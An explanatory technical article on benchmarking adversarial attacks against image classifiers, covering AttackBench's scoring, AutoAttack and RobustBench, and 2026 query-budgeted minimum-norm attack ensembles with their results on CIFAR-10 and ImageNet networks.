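Even the batch size can affect an attack's score. When Cinà and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ attacks on one CIFAR-10 image at a time, PDPGD's score rose from 90.8 to 94.6, enough to overtake PGD, while APGD's rose by only one point. They don't explain why PDPGD gained more, but its 3.8-point gain is larger than the gap between first and fifth place in ℓ2.

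The results for individual networks also include some scores that are impossible under the formula. On the augmented network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass in ℓ2. Its success rate of 7.6% equals the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack, so it fooled the network on no further images and should have scored zero, but its listed score is 70.9. These errors should hardly affect the top of the ranking, because the best attacks succeeded on nearly every image, but they make the order near the bottom unreliable.

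AttackBench is also limited to untargeted attacks with default settings, and tuning improved FMN on every network in the HO-FMN tests. Because the networks and images are public, a developer could also tune a new attack to the benchmark. Cinà and colleagues suggest checking for this with a hidden set of images. They also note that no attack scored 100%, so combining several should give smaller distances than any one alone. Ensembles from 2026 combine attacks in this way.

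## 2026: combining attacks under a query budget

An attack ensemble runs several attacks on the same image and keeps the best result, because one attack can succeed where another fails. The most widely used ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four fixed attacks at a single radius. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which give a distance for every image. They chose the attacks with a search that divides a fixed number of queries among them.

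### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would have no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the logit ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 iterations each.
3. Targeted FAB, also with nine classes and 100 iterations each.
4. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's scores, for 5,000 queries.

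APGD adjusts its own step size, which starts at twice the radius. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving the step size, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

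Each of the four attacks does badly on some networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was higher than under the best single attack by up to 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD. The ensemble found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks, by more than ten points for 13 of them. *Mind the Box* added an ℓ1 version, which uses ℓ1-APGD for both APGD attacks.

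The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its standard figures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) fixed the radius for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. It excluded networks that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop to make a prediction, because no standard attack is reliable on them.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients should rarely find much that the others missed, so such a drop suggests gradient masking. On the defence where FAB had found no adversarial examples, AutoAttack reported a robust accuracy of 18.5%, but 30 runs of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%.

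For each network, the RobustBench leaderboard lists both AutoAttack's robust accuracy and the lowest that anyone has found. In April 2026, it listed 38 networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Other attacks had found lower accuracy than AutoAttack for four of them. Three of the differences were at most 0.11 percentage points, but the fourth reduced a network's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25% and moved it out of first place.

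AutoAttack does not measure how far each image is from the decision boundary. If APGD succeeds at a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack records a success and drops the image, whether the boundary is 1/255 or 7/255 away. FAB is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that searches for the smallest perturbation, and it runs only on images that APGD failed to break. Like PGD, AutoAttack therefore needs a new run for every radius on a robustness curve.

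### Where AutoAttack's queries go

AutoAttack uses about 200 queries on an image that the first attack breaks and about 9,800 on one that none of the four attacks breaks, so robust networks take the most queries to test. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured how much each attack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows robust accuracy and average queries per image in ℓ∞ for two of their networks, one trained adversarially and the other a k-WTA network, which masks its gradients.

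| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained | Queries | k-WTA | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 34.4% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 1,440 | 23.3% | 610 |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 | 23.3% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.7% | 1,766 |

On the first network, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the queries without breaking any additional images. On the second, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and keeping the full ensemble for networks that might mask their gradients.

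Earlier work had already tried to reduce the computation such evaluations need. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a method that learns which starting points work well against a network and stops attacking images that seem too hard. It needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing methods.

### Dividing the queries by gain

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) use an algorithm to choose the attacks. The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. An image counts only once however many attacks break it, so adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more additional images than adding it to a subset of that ensemble. Liu and colleagues used this property to prove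 that the ensemble's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible for the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble. They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and these matched or beat earlier ensembles on 44 of 45 defences.

Their method still uses one fixed radius. Scionis and colleagues replaced the number of broken images with AttackBench's optimality score, which compares an attack's distances with the smallest that any attack in the pool found. The pool contains σ-zero for ℓ0, DDN and PDGD for ℓ2, ALMA for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and FMN and PDPGD for all four norms. They also added APGDmin, a new version of APGD for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

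Each attack ran once without a target and once towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. All except ALMA and DDN also ran from five random starting points. A run lasted 500 iterations, or 1,000 queries, and Scionis and colleagues recorded its best distance every ten queries. They could then calculate the score of any combination of shorter runs without rerunning any attack.

The search starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it can raise any one run's allocation to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000. It makes the increase that adds the most to the score per extra query, averaged over 17 training networks.

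For example, suppose attack A scores 90% with 300 queries and attack B scores 94% with 1,000. If these are the only options, the search picks A first because it gains 0.3 points per query, compared with 0.094 for B. In the next step, suppose raising A to 1,000 queries would bring the ensemble to 93%, while adding B with 200 queries would bring it to 92%. The search picks B because it gains 0.01 points per query, compared with 0.004 for A.

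Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 total queries. Each ensemble contains the one before it, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue the same runs later. During the search, a run towards a less likely class can't get more queries than one towards a more likely class, and an attack must have an ordinary run before it gets random restarts.

As in the earlier method, adding an attack helps less as the ensemble grows, because only the smallest distance found for each image counts. But Scionis and colleagues describe their search as a heuristic and don't prove how close it comes to the best allocation.

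The rule also favours attacks that start quickly. If any attack scores more than 50% with 100 queries (50 iterations), a longer first run can't gain more per query, because the score can't exceed 100%. The search then first picks the attack that scores highest after 50 iterations. That attack stays in the ensemble even if later choices make it redundant, because the search never removes queries it has assigned.

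### APGDmin: an adaptive radius for APGD

In AttackBench, APGD needed a search over radii to find each minimum distance. APGDmin finds it in a single run by adapting the radius as FMN does. The radius starts from an estimate of the distance, shrinks after the attack succeeds and grows otherwise.

The step size has to change with the radius. If the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, APGDmin cuts the step from 1 to 0.5, keeping it at twice the radius. A step of 1 would be four times the new radius, and the projection would undo most of it.

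When APGDmin halves its step at a checkpoint, it restarts from the smallest perturbation that has caused an error, whereas APGD restarts from the point with the highest loss. APGD's choice makes sense when any error within the radius counts.

In ℓ1, APGDmin keeps ℓ1-APGD's exact projection, which FMN lacks, and adapts the number of entries it changes, as ℓ1-APGD does. Scionis and colleagues ran APGDmin once with cross-entropy and once with the logit ratio, and treated the two versions as separate attacks in the search.

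### The attacks chosen for each norm

The table shows how many queries each attack received in total, including restarts and targeted runs. It combines the two versions of APGDmin.

| Norm | Attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 3,200 | 5,900 | 8,500 |
| ℓ0 | PDPGD | 600 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin | 2,900 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
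| ℓ1 | FMN | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ℓ2 | APGDmin | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin | 3,200 | 7,000 | 7,500 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ℓ2 ensemble differs most from the AttackBench ranking. DDN, FMN and PDPGD received no queries, although DDN ranked first in AttackBench. ALMA ranked far lower but received a full run even in the smallest ensemble. An attack is useful in an ensemble if it finds smaller perturbations than the other members on some images, and other attacks can compensate on networks like the two that lowered ALMA's rank. DDN may still be the better choice for someone who runs only one attack.

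In ℓ0, σ-zero received most of the queries at every budget. PDPGD also received a substantial share, despite its poor ℓ0 results in AttackBench. Scionis and colleagues may have helped PDPGD by using its ℓ2/3 proximal operator instead of the one that deletes small entries.

FMN's small role in ℓ1 may result from the search rule. Its ordinary run gets 100 queries at every budget, which is consistent with the search choosing it early for its speed and never extending it. In ℓ∞, PDPGD received 3,500 of the last 4,000 queries, which suggests that further runs of APGDmin would have improved the results little.

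At 12,000 queries, restarts and targeted runs take up between 72% and 85% of the total, partly because no run can exceed 1,000 queries, so the search has to start new ones. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it spends far more queries on random restarts than on targeted runs, which get none in ℓ1 and only 100 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack does the opposite, running APGD with nine targets and no restarts.

### Results on 13 other networks

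Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks that the search had not used, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table shows the mean optimality scores in percent and the number of networks on which the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Matched or beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 97.1 | 99.3 | – |
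| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 |

Mean scores on these networks were within 0.4 points of those on the 17 training networks, so the allocations carry over well. However, nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code release as a training network, so this is an easier test than 13 unrelated networks would be. Scionis and colleagues also used the largest ensembles to rank all 30 defences by the area under their robustness curves, which avoids choosing a radius.

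A second comparison uses the radii at which AutoAttack normally runs. For CIFAR-10, these are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet, they are 40, 3 and 4/255. The table shows the results of the 12,000-query ensembles and AutoAttack's average number of queries per image.

| Norm | Matched or beaten | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's queries, mean | Range across networks |
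|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 1,565 | 219–3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 4,322 | 372–7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 5,062 | 192–6,691 |

In ℓ∞, the ensemble beat AutoAttack on one network, tied with it on four, and did worse on all five ImageNet networks, by up to 0.9 points. The average deficit was only 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, but the ensemble used more than twice as many queries.

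The ℓ2 lead comes largely from three ImageNet networks, where robust accuracy was 3.9 to 4.8 points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. RobustBench tests each network in the norm it was trained for, but none of the 13 networks here was trained against ℓ2 perturbations (12 were trained against ℓ∞ and one against ℓ0). Four of the CIFAR-10 networks used to build the ensembles were trained against ℓ2 alone, and on these, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than 0.1 points. On the usual leaderboard test, the new ensembles therefore improve little on AutoAttack in ℓ2 and not at all in ℓ∞.

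AutoAttack also needs fewer queries at a single radius. In ℓ1, it used fewer than 4,000 on each of the 13 networks. The smallest ensemble used more on every network and still left robust accuracy higher on 11 of them.

For an evaluator who wants the whole curve, the ensembles need fewer queries than AutoAttack. If AutoAttack runs at ten radii spread evenly over the distances, about half the images survive at a typical radius, and the total is roughly 50,000 queries per image. The largest ensemble needs 12,000 and gives a distance for each image. This count excludes the work of building the ensembles, which required running every attack in the pool in full on the training networks. Evaluators who use the published allocations don't have to repeat that work.

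The smaller ensembles can also save queries when an evaluator compares two defences. Suppose a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so the evaluator can reject the new defence early. In an example from their ℓ∞ tests, Scionis and colleagues conclude that the rejected network is less robust at every radius, but they have shown this only for their ensembles. The older defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it.

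### How reliable the comparison is

AutoAttack's optimality scores are approximate because Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per network and joined the results with straight lines. Nine of the radii were percentiles of the distances their pool had found, and the tenth was the standard radius. Where the true curve lies below a line, the estimated area is too large and AutoAttack's score is too low, and the errors are reversed where the curve lies above.

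Even a small sag in the curve between radii can noticeably lower AutoAttack's score. Suppose robust accuracy falls from 50% at one radius to 40% at the next and is 44% halfway between them, where a straight line gives 45%. If the curve sagged similarly between all the radii, the line would be about 0.7 points too high on average. This would lower AutoAttack's score by about 1.2 points for a network with 90% ordinary accuracy and a reference curve that averages 35%. The actual differences in mean score were 0.3 points in ℓ∞, 1.1 in ℓ1 and 2.4 in ℓ2.

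The largest ensembles also do best in ℓ1 and ℓ2 in the tests at a single radius, which don't rely on this approximation, so their lead in those norms is probably real for the networks tested. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack does better in these tests, which leaves little evidence that the ensemble is stronger.

The reference distances come from the same pool as the ensembles, so an ensemble with enough queries would score 100% by definition. AutoAttack did not contribute to the reference. On the ImageNet network with the 0.9-point deficit in ℓ∞, it broke at least nine images within the radius that the 12,000-query ensemble failed to break, though other runs in the pool may have broken some of them. The ensemble's score of 99.4% on this network is relative to the reference distances, so it does not mean that the ensemble's distances are within 0.6% of the true minimum.

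The pool also has no separate run of FAB or the Brendel–Bethge attack, so the search could not choose either. Melis and colleagues found that running FAB after the two APGD attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points. But they tested it only at a fixed radius, where finding a smaller perturbation for an image that APGD has already broken does not change robust accuracy. In a minimum-norm ensemble, finding that smaller perturbation would raise the score.

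All the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles can't reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients. Adding runs or queries may not help if all the gradients are misleading. The search uses only distances and query counts, so it could include attacks that don't need gradients, but nobody has tested such an ensemble. For now, an evaluator can pick one radius and run Square Attack separately on the images that the ensemble failed to break at that radius. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than RobustBench's threshold of 0.2 points, the ensemble's distances are probably too large.
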